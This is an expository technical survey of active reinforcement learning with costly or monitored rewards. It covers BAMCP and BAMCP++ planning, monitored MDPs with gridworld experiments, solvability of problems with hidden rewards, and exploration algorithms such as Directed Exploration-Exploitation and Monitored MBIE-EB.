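An agent that plans over its beliefs doesn't need a separate query limit for each reward, but there are usually far too many possible beliefs to consider them all. Monte Carlo tree search avoids this by simulating possible futures one at a time and concentrating on the promising ones. In 2012, Guez and colleagues adapted it to unknown environments as Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Schulze and Evans applied BAMCP to active reinforcement learning, found that it queried far too little, and developed an improved version, BAMCP++.

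### How BAMCP chooses an action

Before every real action, the agent builds a search tree. The root is its current state and belief, and each branch is an action together with what the agent might see next. For each action $a$ at each node $n$, the agent stores $N(n,a)$, the number of simulations that have taken the action, and $Q(n,a)$, their average return from that point on. Each simulation has four steps:

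1. The agent draws one environment from its belief. In the trial of the unproven treatment, that means drawing a single cure rate, say 0.62, which then applies to every simulated patient who gets the treatment.
2. The agent moves down the tree from the root. At each node it takes the action with the highest $Q(n,a) + u\sqrt{\ln N(n)/N(n,a)}$, where $N(n)$ is the number of visits to the node and $u$ sets how readily the agent tries neglected actions.
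3. When the agent reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node there. It then plays the remaining steps with a quick, simple policy, which is called a rollout.
4. The agent adds up the simulated rewards and updates the averages for every action it took inside the tree.

After thousands of simulations, the agent takes the root action with the highest average in the real environment, updates its belief and plans again.

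The formula in the second step is the upper-confidence rule from ordinary bandits. When this kind of optimism guides an agent's real actions, it stops the agent from querying. Here it only guides which futures the agent simulates, and the agent doesn't pay for simulated queries.

The agent doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because sampling at the root has the same effect. Suppose it starts from a Beta(1,1) belief and runs 3,000 simulations in which the first two patients get the new treatment and the agent queries both. About 1,500 of the first patients recover. Higher cure rates produce more recoveries, so the cure rates in those 1,500 simulations average 2/3. About 1,000 of the second patients in those simulations therefore recover too, which matches the 2/3 that Bayes' rule gives after one success. Guez and colleagues save more time by drawing only the parts of the environment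 that a simulation visits, which made planning 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

Half the time, BAMCP's rollouts follow a Q-learner that trains on the agent's real experience, and otherwise they choose actions at random. BAMCP had the highest score on all four standard problems it was tested on, and in the maze it collected 965 points against 818 for the next-best method.

### Queries in the tree

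Schulze and Evans run this search on the Bayes-adaptive MDP for active reinforcement learning, where the agent can take each action with or without a query. Without a query, the simulation adds the reward to the return, but the tree doesn't branch on it. With a query, the simulation also subtracts $c$, and the tree has a separate branch for each reward the agent might see. The rollouts never query, because the rollout policy doesn't learn from the rewards it observes.

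Queries make the tree grow quickly. In a bandit with two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, each step has six branches: one for each arm without a query, and two for each arm with a query. Over 15 trials, there are about 470 billion possible histories. An agent that runs 200,000 simulations adds at most 200,000 nodes, too few to fill the first seven levels.

With unlimited simulations, this doesn't matter. The upper-confidence rule keeps sending the agent back to every branch, so the tree eventually covers every possible future. The rollouts then no longer affect the result, and the averages at the root approach the values of Bayes-optimal play. Guez and colleagues prove this convergence, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\ln N / N$ for large enough numbers of simulations $N$. They also warn that the search can go wrong for long periods when the best policy is in a part of the tree where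 most returns are low. The part of the tree that follows a query is often like this.

### Why plain BAMCP hardly ever queries

Consider 15 trials with two arms, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief about each and a query cost of $c = 0.5$. An agent that never queries expects a total reward of 7.5. Suppose instead that it queries only the first trial. If that trial succeeds, its estimate for the arm rises to 3/4 and it stays with that arm. If the trial fails, the estimate falls to 1/4 and it switches to the other arm, whose estimate is still 1/2. It therefore expects 0.625 per trial over the other 14 trials. The first trial's expected reward of 0.5 cancels the query cost, so the total is 8.75.

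If the agent queries and then picks arms at random, it still expects 0.5 on every trial but has paid 0.5 for the query, so its expected total is 7. The query gains 1.25 if the agent uses the answer in all 14 later trials and loses 0.5 if it never uses it. To break even, the agent has to use the answer in four of those trials and can guess in the rest.

BAMCP's rollouts ignore the rewards that simulated queries reveal. Schulze and Evans point out that even if a simulated arm gives a reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is still just as likely to choose the other arm. The rollout policy learns only from rewards the agent has queried in the real environment. Schulze and Evans call the result a vicious circle, in which the Q-learner learns only if the agent queries, the agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, and simulated queries lead to higher returns only if later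 play uses what they reveal.

The upper-confidence rule makes this worse. With $u = 3$, the value that Guez and colleagues used, an action that looks 0.5 worse than the best one receives only about 440 of 200,000 simulations. The agent would have to learn how to use the answer over 14 further trials from those 440 simulations.

### Two repairs

The first change BAMCP++ makes is to the rollouts. At the start of each simulation, the agent copies its Q-learner and trains the copy on the rewards it queries in that simulation. If a simulated query of the first arm returns a 1, the copy's estimate for that arm rises, and the rest of the rollout picks the arm more often. The agent discards the copy when the simulation ends. Guez and colleagues had considered rollout policies that depend on the sampled environment, but noted that these usually take more computation. The learning rollouts of BAMCP++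 are indeed slower.

The other fix in BAMCP++ is delayed tree expansion, which means the agent runs several rollouts from a new node before using the upper-confidence rule to choose among the actions there. In plain BAMCP, the agent starts favouring some actions at a new node after very few simulations, when the averages are still mostly noise. In the 15-trial bandit, the return under random play has a standard deviation of about 4, so an unlucky start can easily make a query look bad.

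Both changes preserve the guarantee because the tree still eventually covers everything. They are meant to produce better estimates from the number of simulations an agent can run in practice.

### The two-armed bandit

Schulze and Evans tested both algorithms on a bandit whose arms succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, at $c = 0.5$, with up to 40 trials. Each algorithm started from Beta(0.5, 0.5) beliefs and ran 200,000 simulations per decision. They tuned the search settings over a grid of values and averaged the results over 100 runs.

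With more than 15 trials, BAMCP++ earned about as much as an agent that knows the better arm but pays for three queries. Over 40 trials, such an agent would earn 30.5 on average, while an agent choosing at random would earn 20. Plain BAMCP's earnings were closer to the random agent's. It almost never queried with 30 trials and queried only with low probability with 50, although a Bayes-optimal agent would be certain to query in the first few trials in both cases.

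Schulze and Evans did not compare BAMCP++ with the Bayes-optimal policy, which they describe as hard to compute. At this size, though, it is feasible. Over 40 trials, there are only 135,751 possible combinations of successes and failures on the two arms, and a computer can work backward through all of them. The comparison would have shown how much of the remaining shortfall came from the search and how much from the agent's initial ignorance.

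In shorter bandits, BAMCP++ had the same weakness as BAMCP. By the calculation above, one query is worthwhile whenever there are at least six trials. But with 15 trials, BAMCP++ still wrongly estimated after 100,000 simulations that it was better not to query on the first trial. Schulze and Evans explain that a query is worthwhile only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards, and most simulated futures that begin with a query are bad.

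The two options are also very close in value. An agent that skips the query on the first trial can still make it on the second, and then expects 8.625 in total instead of 8.75. The search therefore has to detect a difference of 0.125 among returns that vary by 4 or more, which takes thousands of simulations of each option even if all later play is right. Postponing the query once reduces the expected return very little, but an agent that postpones it on every trial never queries and loses the full 1.25.

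### The same weakness with free rewards

Schulze and Evans also tested whether BAMCP's trouble was specific to paid rewards. They used the Double-Loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which two loops of length $L$ meet at the starting state and the best policy is to go all the way round the left loop. The agent knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. With $L = 4$, Guez and colleagues had found that BAMCP earned an average total reward of 387.6 over 1,000 steps, more than any rival. Schulze and Evans kept the same exploration constant and 10,000 simulations, and lengthened the loops up to $L = 10$. BAMCP's performance fell rapidly beyond $L = 4$ and ended up no better than a simple Q-learner's.

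The reason is the same as in the bandit. Suppose the agent has tried both loops and believes that the far end of the left one is probably worse than the right loop. Exploring the far end further is worthwhile only because the agent can return there many times if it turns out to be better. If the simulations don't include those return trips, the agent sees no reason to explore. This situation is common in active reinforcement learning because every query has an immediate cost and a later benefit.

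### Random problems and long horizons

The larger tests compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners that have rules for querying. With the First-N heuristic, the agent queries each state-action pair on its first $N$ visits. After that, it no longer chooses the pair when it explores at random. The other Q-learner used a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH) adapted to several states. It queries as long as

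$$c\,\mu < E\,(Q_{\max} - \bar V),$$

where $E$ is the number of episodes left, $Q_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the best possible return per episode, and $\bar V$ is the value of the best policy the agent knows. The constant $\mu$ stands in for the number of queries it would take to change the agent's mind, which is hard to estimate in an MDP.

Schulze and Evans generated 25 random problems with five states and three actions, and set $c = 0.5$. They also tested on the fork problems, where an agent earns at most 1 per episode. BAMCP++ used 200,000 simulations per decision in every experiment. The table shows average returns for the random problems and some of the fork problems.

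| Problem | Episodes | BAMCP++ | MCCH | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 4 unavoidable actions | 30 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, 4 unavoidable actions | 50 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early Fork, 5-step branches | 30 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 5-step branches | 50 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

On the random problems, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without making more queries, which suggests that it chose its queries better. It also had the advantage of using the distribution that generated the problems as its prior. First-N benefited from that distribution only through its settings, which Schulze and Evans tuned on problems of the same kind. They tuned MCCH separately for every row of the table, because with one fixed setting it queried far too much.

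The last row reverses the ranking. BAMCP++ collected 79% of the maximum in 30 episodes of the Early Fork with five-step branches, but only 66% in 50 episodes. First-N rose from 79% to 86% because it had more time to make up for the cost of its early, indiscriminate queries. Schulze and Evans attribute the drop in BAMCP++ to its having to search a much larger tree with the same simulation budget. Fifty episodes of five steps make 250 steps to plan over, against 100 in the random problems. This explanation fits the results, but they did not rerun the problem with more simulations, and the prior from the random problems may also have suited the forks poorly.

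### Bayes-adaptive planners since BAMCP++

Plain BAMCP is still in use, and its rollouts are still a weak point. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends it to tasks with logical rules about what the agent must do and in what order. For discrete states, the extension keeps BAMCP's original rollout policy, a Q-learner trained on real experience. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), BAMCP's routes across a grid had about twice the path cost of those found by D\*, a standard route-planning algorithm. Very few of BAMCP's random rollouts reached the goal, and the examples shown had not reached it after about 120 steps.

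The main advance replaces the rollout with a neural network that estimates the value of a new node directly. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks with continuous states and actions. Its agent learns several models of the environment from recorded data, and its belief is a set of weights on those models. The agent averaged 80.25 on twelve simulated-robot tasks, against 76.5 for the closest competing method. In a simulated fusion reactor, its average return was −20.6 with the tree search and −28.0 without it. The recorded data include every reward, so the agent does not need to query for rewards.

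A network that takes the belief as input could, in principle, fix the problem that BAMCP++ only reduces. In the 15-trial bandit, a network that had learned the value of each belief would assign $14 \times 0.75 = 10.5$ to the position after a successful query and $14 \times 0.5 = 7$ to the position after a failure. The average is 8.75, the correct value of querying, and the search would need to look only one step ahead to find it.

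*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner of this type. Each node of its tree stores a learned summary of the belief, which the networks that guide the search take as input. On six versions of three standard POMDPs, the planner always led or was competitive, while each of the four rival planners fell far behind at least once. It knows the rules of each problem in advance, including the reward function. If the agent had to pay to see its rewards, the vicious circle might return in a new form. The networks train on the agent's own episodes, so an agent that rarely queries would rarely reach the informed beliefs that the networks need to learn about.

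More planning doesn't always help an agent that has also learned how to update its beliefs. In *VariBASed*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on many related tasks so that a neural network could update its belief, then had it plan by simulating a set of possible futures. A larger planning budget clearly improved performance on a gridworld but slightly reduced it on a problem of finding the maximum of an unknown function, perhaps because the noise in smaller searches led the agent to explore more. In both tasks, the agent saw its rewards without having to query for them.

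Other recent agents pay for information other than rewards. In *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests*, by Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024), the agent can pay to see the full state. The planner searches a graph instead of a tree, so histories leading to the same situation share a node and the requests don't make the search grow exponentially. Guez and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they merged equivalent histories in BAMCP, because the search already tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths. Merging may therefore help little with the 470 billion histories in the bandit, even though only 3,876 combinations of successes and failures are possible.

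*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) drops the search and trains a policy to identify the right hypothesis, with a penalty for each extra step. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to guess a hidden target after consulting tools that each have a price. The Bayes-optimal policy can be computed exactly for this task, so they could check what the transformers had learned. Transformers trained on the final outcome behaved most like the Bayes-optimal policy, while those trained on a score for immediate progress behaved most like the one-step knowledge gradient. Fine-tuning a small language model on written descriptions of the tools gave the same pattern. An agent can therefore learn to plan its queries without search, but it can also learn the short-sighted rule if its training rewards each query separately.

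None of these experiments tests a planner when there is a penalty for seeing the reward. The closest test, in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), doesn't use tree search. Its agent sends people notifications that encourage them to exercise, and its reward is each user's commitment to being active, which it sees only if it sends a survey. The penalty is indirect, because too many surveys make users less engaged and the notifications less effective. The agent keeps a belief about the user's commitment and learns the value of surveying from experience.

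Gao and colleagues tested it on 42 simulated users, modelled on participants in a real study. When surveys did a little harm and the best choice of notification depended on the user's commitment, the agent did much better than one that always surveyed or one that never did. When surveys did no harm, always surveying was slightly better. When commitment made little difference to the best choice, never surveying did best. Because a user's commitment changes from day to day, a new survey can be worth sending at any time, whereas an agent learning fixed rewards eventually stops querying.

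## Gridworlds with a monitor that decides which rewards are seen

The bandit rules, query limits and tree searches all assume that an agent sees a reward whenever it pays. This assumption fails for a household robot that relies on its owner's judgement. While the owner is out, the robot's requests go unanswered, and it may have to wait or move to a room with a working sensor. Parisi and colleagues designed the monitored MDP for such cases. It adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees each reward.

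### The environment and the monitor

The environment is an ordinary MDP with states $S^e$, actions $A^e$, transitions $P^e$ and rewards $R^e$. The monitor has its own states $S^m$, actions $A^m$, transitions $P^m$ and rewards $R^m$. At every step the agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process. The next monitor state is a random draw from

$$P^m(s^m_{t+1} \mid s^m_t, s^e_t, a^m_t, a^e_t),$$

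so what the agent does in the environment can change the monitor. The monitor never changes the environment's states or rewards.

The monitor function $M$ determines what the agent sees in place of the environment reward $r^e_t$:

$$\hat r^e_t \sim M(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t).$$

In the examples below, $\hat r^e_t$ is either the true reward or ⊥. The agent also receives a monitor reward $r^m_t$, which it always sees. This reward is usually negative but can be positive. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e_t + r^m_t$, including rewards it does not see.

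For the robot, the monitor state might record whether the owner is at home and which sensors work. The environment state is not an input to $M$, so a sensor that covers only the kitchen has to be modeled through $P^m$, which changes the monitor state to "covered" when the robot walks into the kitchen.

### Three grids

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the model with three 3×3 grids. The agent starts in the top-left cell and can move in four directions. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 50 steps. The discount factor is 0.99.

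- **Simple** has no other rewards. At each step the agent can ask to see its reward, at a cost of 0.2. Otherwise it sees ⊥.
- **Penalty** adds cells that give −10.
- **Button** has the same penalties but no request. The agent turns the monitor on or off by moving down against a button in the bottom-right cell. While the monitor is on, the agent sees every reward and loses 0.2 per step. The monitor's state at the start of each episode is random.

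In Simple and Penalty, the best policy is to take the shortest safe route to the goal and never ask to see the reward. In Button, the agent should also turn the monitor off on the way if it starts on.

Simple and Penalty are active reinforcement learning problems with $c = 0.2$. The monitor has one state and two actions, ask and don't ask, and requests always succeed. The monitor reward is $-c$ for asking and 0 otherwise, so $r^e_t + r^m_t$ equals Schulze and Evans's $R(s_t, a_t) - i_t c$. Active reinforcement learning is therefore the special case with this kind of monitor.

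Button falls outside that case, because the agent has to walk to a particular cell before it can see anything, and then receives a penalty at every step until it returns. Parisi and colleagues also tested three harder monitors. One consists of five devices, of which a random one is on at each step. Asking that device reveals the reward for a penalty of 0.2, while asking any other reveals nothing and earns 0.001. Another monitor starts on and has a 20% chance of switching off for good at each step, whatever the agent does. The last has no penalty and runs on a battery that lasts seven steps. The agent earns an extra 1 if the battery is empty when it reaches the goal, so using this monitor can increase its total reward.

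Some restrictions from the original formulation remain. $M$ takes only the current reward as input, so the model cannot directly represent a person who needs a minute to reach a verdict, or an agent that asks about an action it isn't taking.

### Five ways to handle a blank

Parisi and colleagues trained five versions of Q-learning on each grid, which differ only in how they handle ⊥. Over 100 runs of 10,000 steps, each version always settled on the same behaviour:

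| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Asks only on reaching the goal | Same, and crosses penalty cells without asking | Turns the monitor on before reaching the goal, crosses penalty cells unseen |
| Skip the update | Always asks | Always asks | Leaves the monitor on; moves at random when it is off |
| Two value functions, combined jointly | Best policy | Best policy | Gets stuck at the start when the monitor is on |
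| Two value functions, used in sequence | Best policy | Best policy | Leaves the monitor on |
| Learn a reward model | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

The calculations below explain these results. They assume a layout that reproduces the reported behaviour, with the goal in the top-right cell and penalties in the top and middle cells of the centre column. In this layout, the direct route takes two moves and crosses one penalty cell, and the safe route takes six moves around the bottom.

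If the agent counts ⊥ as 0, an unseen penalty or goal reward adds nothing to its estimated return. It therefore asks only on the last move, which it records as $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. In Penalty, it estimates a return of $0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.79$ for the direct route and 0.76 for the safe route, so it takes the direct route. Its actual return is −9.21.

Other constants do no better. An agent that counts ⊥ as −10 always seeks monitoring, because no visible reward is worse than −10. An agent that counts ⊥ as 1 avoids monitoring and wanders around the grid instead of going to the goal, because every step with an unseen reward appears to earn as much as the goal, and reaching the goal would end the episode.

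If the agent skips the update whenever it sees ⊥, it learns nothing about moves made without a request. In the main experiments, every estimate started at −10. Taking the safe route and asking at every step is worth about −0.22, so it looks far better than moves without a request, which stay at −10. When the estimates started at 1 instead, the agent never asked and moved at random, because moves without a request kept their high initial value. In Button, the agent can't update anything while the monitor is off, so it doesn't learn how to reach the goal with the monitor off.

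Mohammedalamen and Bowling found the reverse pattern in their plant-watering experiment with neural networks, where the agent that counted ⊥ as 0 asked more often than the one that skipped updates. So how often an agent asks depends on how it stores its estimates and how it treats ⊥. Both versions were suboptimal in both experiments.

**Combining two value functions jointly.** This agent keeps one estimate $Q^e$ for environment rewards, which it updates only when it sees them, and another estimate $Q^m$ for monitor rewards, which it always updates. It takes the action with the highest sum. In the top-left cell of Button with the monitor on, the estimates are:

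| Move | $Q^e$ | $Q^m$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, towards the safe route | 0.951 | −0.788 | 0.163 |
| Right, into a penalty cell | −9.010 | −0.398 | −9.408 |
| Up or left, into the wall | 0.941 | −0.594 | 0.347 |

The agent walks into the wall, stays in the same position and does it again until the episode ends, for a return of about −7.9. The best policy earns 0.15. The agent fails because the two estimates assume different plans after the current step. $Q^e$ assumes the agent will take the safe route, and $Q^m$ assumes it will cross the penalty cell to end the episode quickly and stop paying. Bumping into the wall delays either plan by only one step, so it scores well on both estimates. But the agent can't carry out both plans, so no policy can earn the sum of the estimates, 0.347.

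**The sequential method** picks the best environment action according to $Q^e$, then the best monitor action according to $Q^m$. This avoids the conflict, but Button has no separate monitor actions, so $Q^m$ has no effect on what the agent does. Pressing the button delays the goal by a step, which lowers $Q^e$, so the agent doesn't press it. If the monitor starts on, the agent earns −0.22 instead of 0.15. Parisi and colleagues prove that the sequential method does find the best policy in "invariant" problems, where some policy that is best for the environment alone is also best once monitor rewards count.

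**Learning a reward model.** The last agent keeps a table of the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average in every update, whether or not it sees the reward. After seeing −10 in a penalty cell once, it counts −10 every time it enters that cell. It can therefore learn the value of moving without asking to see the reward, which none of the simpler methods that fill in or skip unseen rewards can do. It also needs only one value function for the total reward.

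### When the reward model is certain to work

Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a reward model converges to an optimal policy in any monitored MDP with finitely many states and actions, under three conditions:

- The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor state to any other.
- If the agent explores forever, it keeps seeing the reward for every environment state and action. It doesn't have to see it in every monitor state.
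- The monitor is truthful, which means that it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

The earlier example with states A, B and C shows why the third condition is there. If the monitor clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, both round trips would appear to give a total reward of 0, and the agent could not tell which one to avoid.

The proof has four steps:

1. The agent never stops exploring, although it explores less and less. By the first condition, it takes every action in every joint state infinitely often.
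2. By the other two conditions, it sees the true reward for every environment state and action infinitely often.
3. Each average in the reward table therefore approaches the true average reward.
4. In the limit, the agent is running ordinary Q-learning on the true average rewards, which is known to converge if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes or how much the agent pays along the way. That matters for active reinforcement learning, where an agent following any optimal final policy never asks to see its reward, and the difficulty is how much it spends before learning such a policy. In the experiments, the agent started with entirely random actions and reduced their share steadily to zero over 10,000 steps. On Simple, about half of the random actions included a request, for roughly 2,500 requests at a total cost of 500. The results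 leave this cost out because Parisi and colleagues scored the policy learned so far, not the rewards earned in training.

The experiments measured how many more steps the agent needed than one that always saw the rewards but still paid the monitor's costs. The table gives the average number of steps before each agent settled on an optimal policy. In the noisy version, each environment reward varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05.

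| Monitor | Fixed rewards: sees all | Fixed rewards: reward model | Noisy rewards: sees all | Noisy rewards: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 6,703 | 10,790 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 5,686 | 9,793 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 5,640 | 11,312 |
| Five devices | 1,568 | 2,146 | 23,087 | 56,346 |
| Switches off at random | 1,911 | 2,109 | 26,977 | 58,790 |
| Battery | 2,157 | 2,252 | 20,197 | 47,342 |

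With fixed rewards, the agent needs to see each reward only once, and it takes 4% to 65% more steps than the agent that sees everything. With noisy rewards, it needs to see each reward many times and takes 1.6 to 2.4 times as many steps. The averages for the reward model leave out the runs in which it failed to reach an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, which happened in 1 to 3 runs out of 100 with the three harder monitors and noisy rewards.

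Random exploration is part of the problem. With five devices, a random monitor action reveals the reward only one time in five, and until the agent has seen the goal's reward, the 0.001 it gets for asking the wrong device is the highest reward it knows of.

### Problems that no agent can solve

If the second condition fails, some reward stays hidden forever, and the agent may never be able to work out the best policy. Parisi and colleagues formalize this by calling two monitored MDPs indistinguishable if they have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, and if every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both. An agent cannot learn from experience which of the two it is in.

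A problem is **solvable** if at least one policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it, and **unsolvable** otherwise. Suppose an agent in a grid can see the goal's reward of 1 and the zeros in the other cells, but the top-middle cell always shows ⊥. The best policy crosses that cell if its hidden reward is 1 and goes around it if the reward is −1. An agent might take the right route by luck, but any algorithm that settles on the best policy for one of these grids settles on a wrong policy for the other.

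A problem is **hopeless** if it is indistinguishable from every other problem with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. A grid whose monitor always shows ⊥ is hopeless. In such a problem, the agent can only learn to maximise the monitor rewards, for example by avoiding penalised requests that never get an answer.

The grid with one hidden cell is unsolvable but not hopeless, because the agent can still learn that reaching the visible 1 is better than collecting zeros. For such cases, Parisi and colleagues propose a worst-case objective:

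$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m'}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,(r^e_t + r^m_t) \;\Big|\; \pi, m'\Big],$$

where $m'$ ranges over all the problems the agent can't distinguish from its own. In the example, the agent assumes the worst about the hidden cell and goes around it to the goal. If the cell is in fact worth 1, the agent misses out, but it has no way to find out.

Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a problem is solvable only if it can be distinguished from every other problem. The two definitions give different results when a hidden reward doesn't affect what the agent should do. Consider a version of Late Fork in which the rewards on the path to the fork always show ⊥ and the two rewards at the fork are visible. Infinitely many problems fit what the agent sees, because the hidden rewards could have any value. But every policy collects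 them, so the same choice at the fork is best in all of these problems. This version is therefore solvable under the first definition but not the stricter one. It also shows that the three conditions for convergence are sufficient but not necessary.

### Spilt water and the owner's absence

The reward model works because its table leaves out the monitor's state. Parisi and colleagues defend this separation with the example of a robot that spills water on the floor. The robot gets negative feedback only when its owner is home, but the spill is just as bad when the owner is out, so the robot should not take a lack of feedback to mean that the spill doesn't matter.

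One alternative is an ordinary MDP in which the penalty comes later, when the owner returns and finds a wet floor. The robot must then work out which of its many actions caused the penalty, and the state must record what the robot did hours earlier. If the water dries before the owner returns, or the robot spills it only where nobody looks, the penalty never arrives, and an agent in this MDP is right to treat the spill as harmless.

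Another alternative is to merge the environment and the monitor into one state and learn a separate reward for each combination. On Penalty, the agent would have one reward estimate for entering a penalty cell with a request and another for entering it without one. It would learn that the first reward is −10 but never observe the second. The agent could not distinguish the real world from one where penalties apply only to moves made with a request, so the merged version of the grid is unsolvable, although the original is solvable. Under the worst-case objective, the agent would have to assume −10 for every move without a request, so it would keep asking forever, like the agent that counted ⊥ as −10.

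A neural network that takes the merged state as input might still carry the −10 over from watched moves to unwatched ones. But nothing in its training data would cause this, so the designer would have to build in the tendency. The separate model has it built in, which is its strength. It also means that the agent assumes, rather than learns, that rewards are the same when nobody is watching.

The assumption can be wrong. If the owner minds the noise of vacuuming only when at home, the owner's presence changes the reward, so the designer has to include it in the environment state as well. The robot then never sees a reward for vacuuming in an empty house, and the problem becomes unsolvable. The designer must decide which facts affect the reward and which affect only whether the agent sees it. The agent can't check that decision, because doing so would require rewards it never sees.

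Separating the monitor from the environment also has practical advantages. A robot that knows when its owner is home can save untested actions for those hours. It can also reuse what it has learned about the monitor when it gets new chores in the same house. Kazemipour and colleagues measured a similar benefit on a larger grid, where a button turned on a monitor that revealed rewards only 5% of the time. An agent that knew the monitor's rules in advance took about 30% fewer steps to find the best worst-case policy than one that had to learn them.

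## Learning when some rewards are rarely or never seen

The convergence proof for the reward model assumes that the agent keeps seeing every reward, but it doesn't cover how the agent should reach the places where rewards are visible. Random exploration can take a long time to reach them, and it can't reveal a reward that the monitor always hides. The agent still has to decide what to assume about such rewards.

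### Going to the least-visited pair

In Directed Exploration-Exploitation, which Parisi and colleagues proposed in 2024, the agent keeps a count $N_t(s,a)$ of how often it has taken each joint action in each joint state. At every step, it takes the pair with the lowest count as its goal, $g$, and computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\ln t}{N_t(g)}.$$

If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold $\bar\beta$, the agent moves toward the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return. When several pairs have the same count, the agent picks among them in a fixed order so that it doesn't change its goal on the way.

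To find its way, the agent keeps a separate table for every possible goal, called a successor function. The table $\hat S_g$ estimates the discounted number of future visits to $g$. The agent learns it with the Q-learning rule, using a reward of 1 for reaching the goal pair and 0 for everything else:

$$\hat S_g(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat S_g(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(\mathbb 1\{(s_t,a_t)=g\} + \gamma \max_{a} \hat S_g(s_{t+1},a)\Big),$$

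where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The agent always knows whether it has just reached $g$, so ⊥ never enters this update. In the corridor with the costly button, one of the goals is to collect the right-hand coin with monitoring on. Following that goal's table takes the agent to the button and then to the coin, whatever it believes the coin is worth.

Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent visits every pair infinitely often while the share of its steps that go on exploration shrinks to zero. In $t$ steps, it sets out for any one pair at most about $\ln t/\bar\beta + 1$ times. If it can reach any pair in at most $D$ steps on average, its total exploration takes at most

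$$|S||A|\,D\left(\frac{\ln t}{\bar\beta} + 1\right)$$

steps in expectation, which is a smaller and smaller fraction of $t$. Under the three conditions for the reward model, the agent therefore converges to an optimal policy.

The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes. In the experiments the threshold was 0.01, so the agent stops exploring only when every pair has about $100 \ln t$ visits by step $t$. The six-by-six grid with requests has 36 cells, five moves and two monitor actions, which makes 360 pairs. Even with no steps spent on travel, the agent would need about 470,000 steps. The experiment lasted 15,000, so the agent was still exploring at the end, which is why it paid to see about half of all its rewards.

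Visiting every pair equally often also becomes more wasteful as the monitor gets more complicated. With four experts, one of whom is available at random at each step, there are ten times as many combinations of monitor state and action as with a single request. Kazemipour and colleagues found that Directed Exploration-Exploitation did worse with four experts.

The method can also fail completely when some reward never appears. The reward model starts with random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and the agent never corrects the estimate for a cell where it always observes ⊥. If the cell's true reward is −10, the agent walks through it as though it were empty. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that the agent would learn to avoid such cells if every estimate started at the lowest possible reward. But it would still visit every state-action pair equally often while learning.

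### The snake and the treasure chest

Kazemipour and colleagues use a choice of three directions to illustrate how an agent should treat a hidden reward. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees the reward for going left. In their test grid, a snake gives a reward of −10, the gold bars 0.1 and the chest 1.

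The worst-case objective for unsolvable problems tells the agent to go up. Kazemipour and colleagues turn this objective into an ordinary planning problem. Let $M$ be the real problem, and let $M_\downarrow$ be a copy in which every reward that the agent can never see equals $r^e_{\min}$, the lowest possible environment reward. A policy is minimax-optimal for $M$ if it is optimal for $M_\downarrow$:

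$$\pi^*_\downarrow \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

One copy is enough because lowering a reward never raises a policy's return, so $M_\downarrow$ is the worst case for every policy. If the agent can see each reward in at least some circumstances, $M_\downarrow$ equals $M$, and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one.

The agent has to know $r^e_{\min}$ in advance. It also has to identify which rewards are permanently hidden, which is difficult because it observes ⊥ whether the reward will appear on the next try or never.

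### Monitored MBIE-EB

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus (Monitored MBIE-EB), extends MBIE-EB, which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008 for ordinary MDPs. In MBIE-EB, the agent builds a model of the environment by averaging its observations, adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the estimated reward of each state-action pair, then plans in this model and follows the plan. The bonus shrinks as the agent visits a pair, so it attracts the agent to pairs it has rarely visited.

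The new algorithm changes this in three ways. First, the agent keeps a separate count for each thing it has to learn. For each joint pair, $n_e$ counts the times the agent has seen the environment reward for that environment state and action, in any monitor state. $n_m$ counts the times it has used the monitor action in that monitor state, and $n$ counts visits to the joint pair, which teach the agent about transitions. Each count has its own bonus, so the agent can reuse what it learns. For example, every step with the monitor on teaches it the cost of monitoring, wherever it is on the grid.

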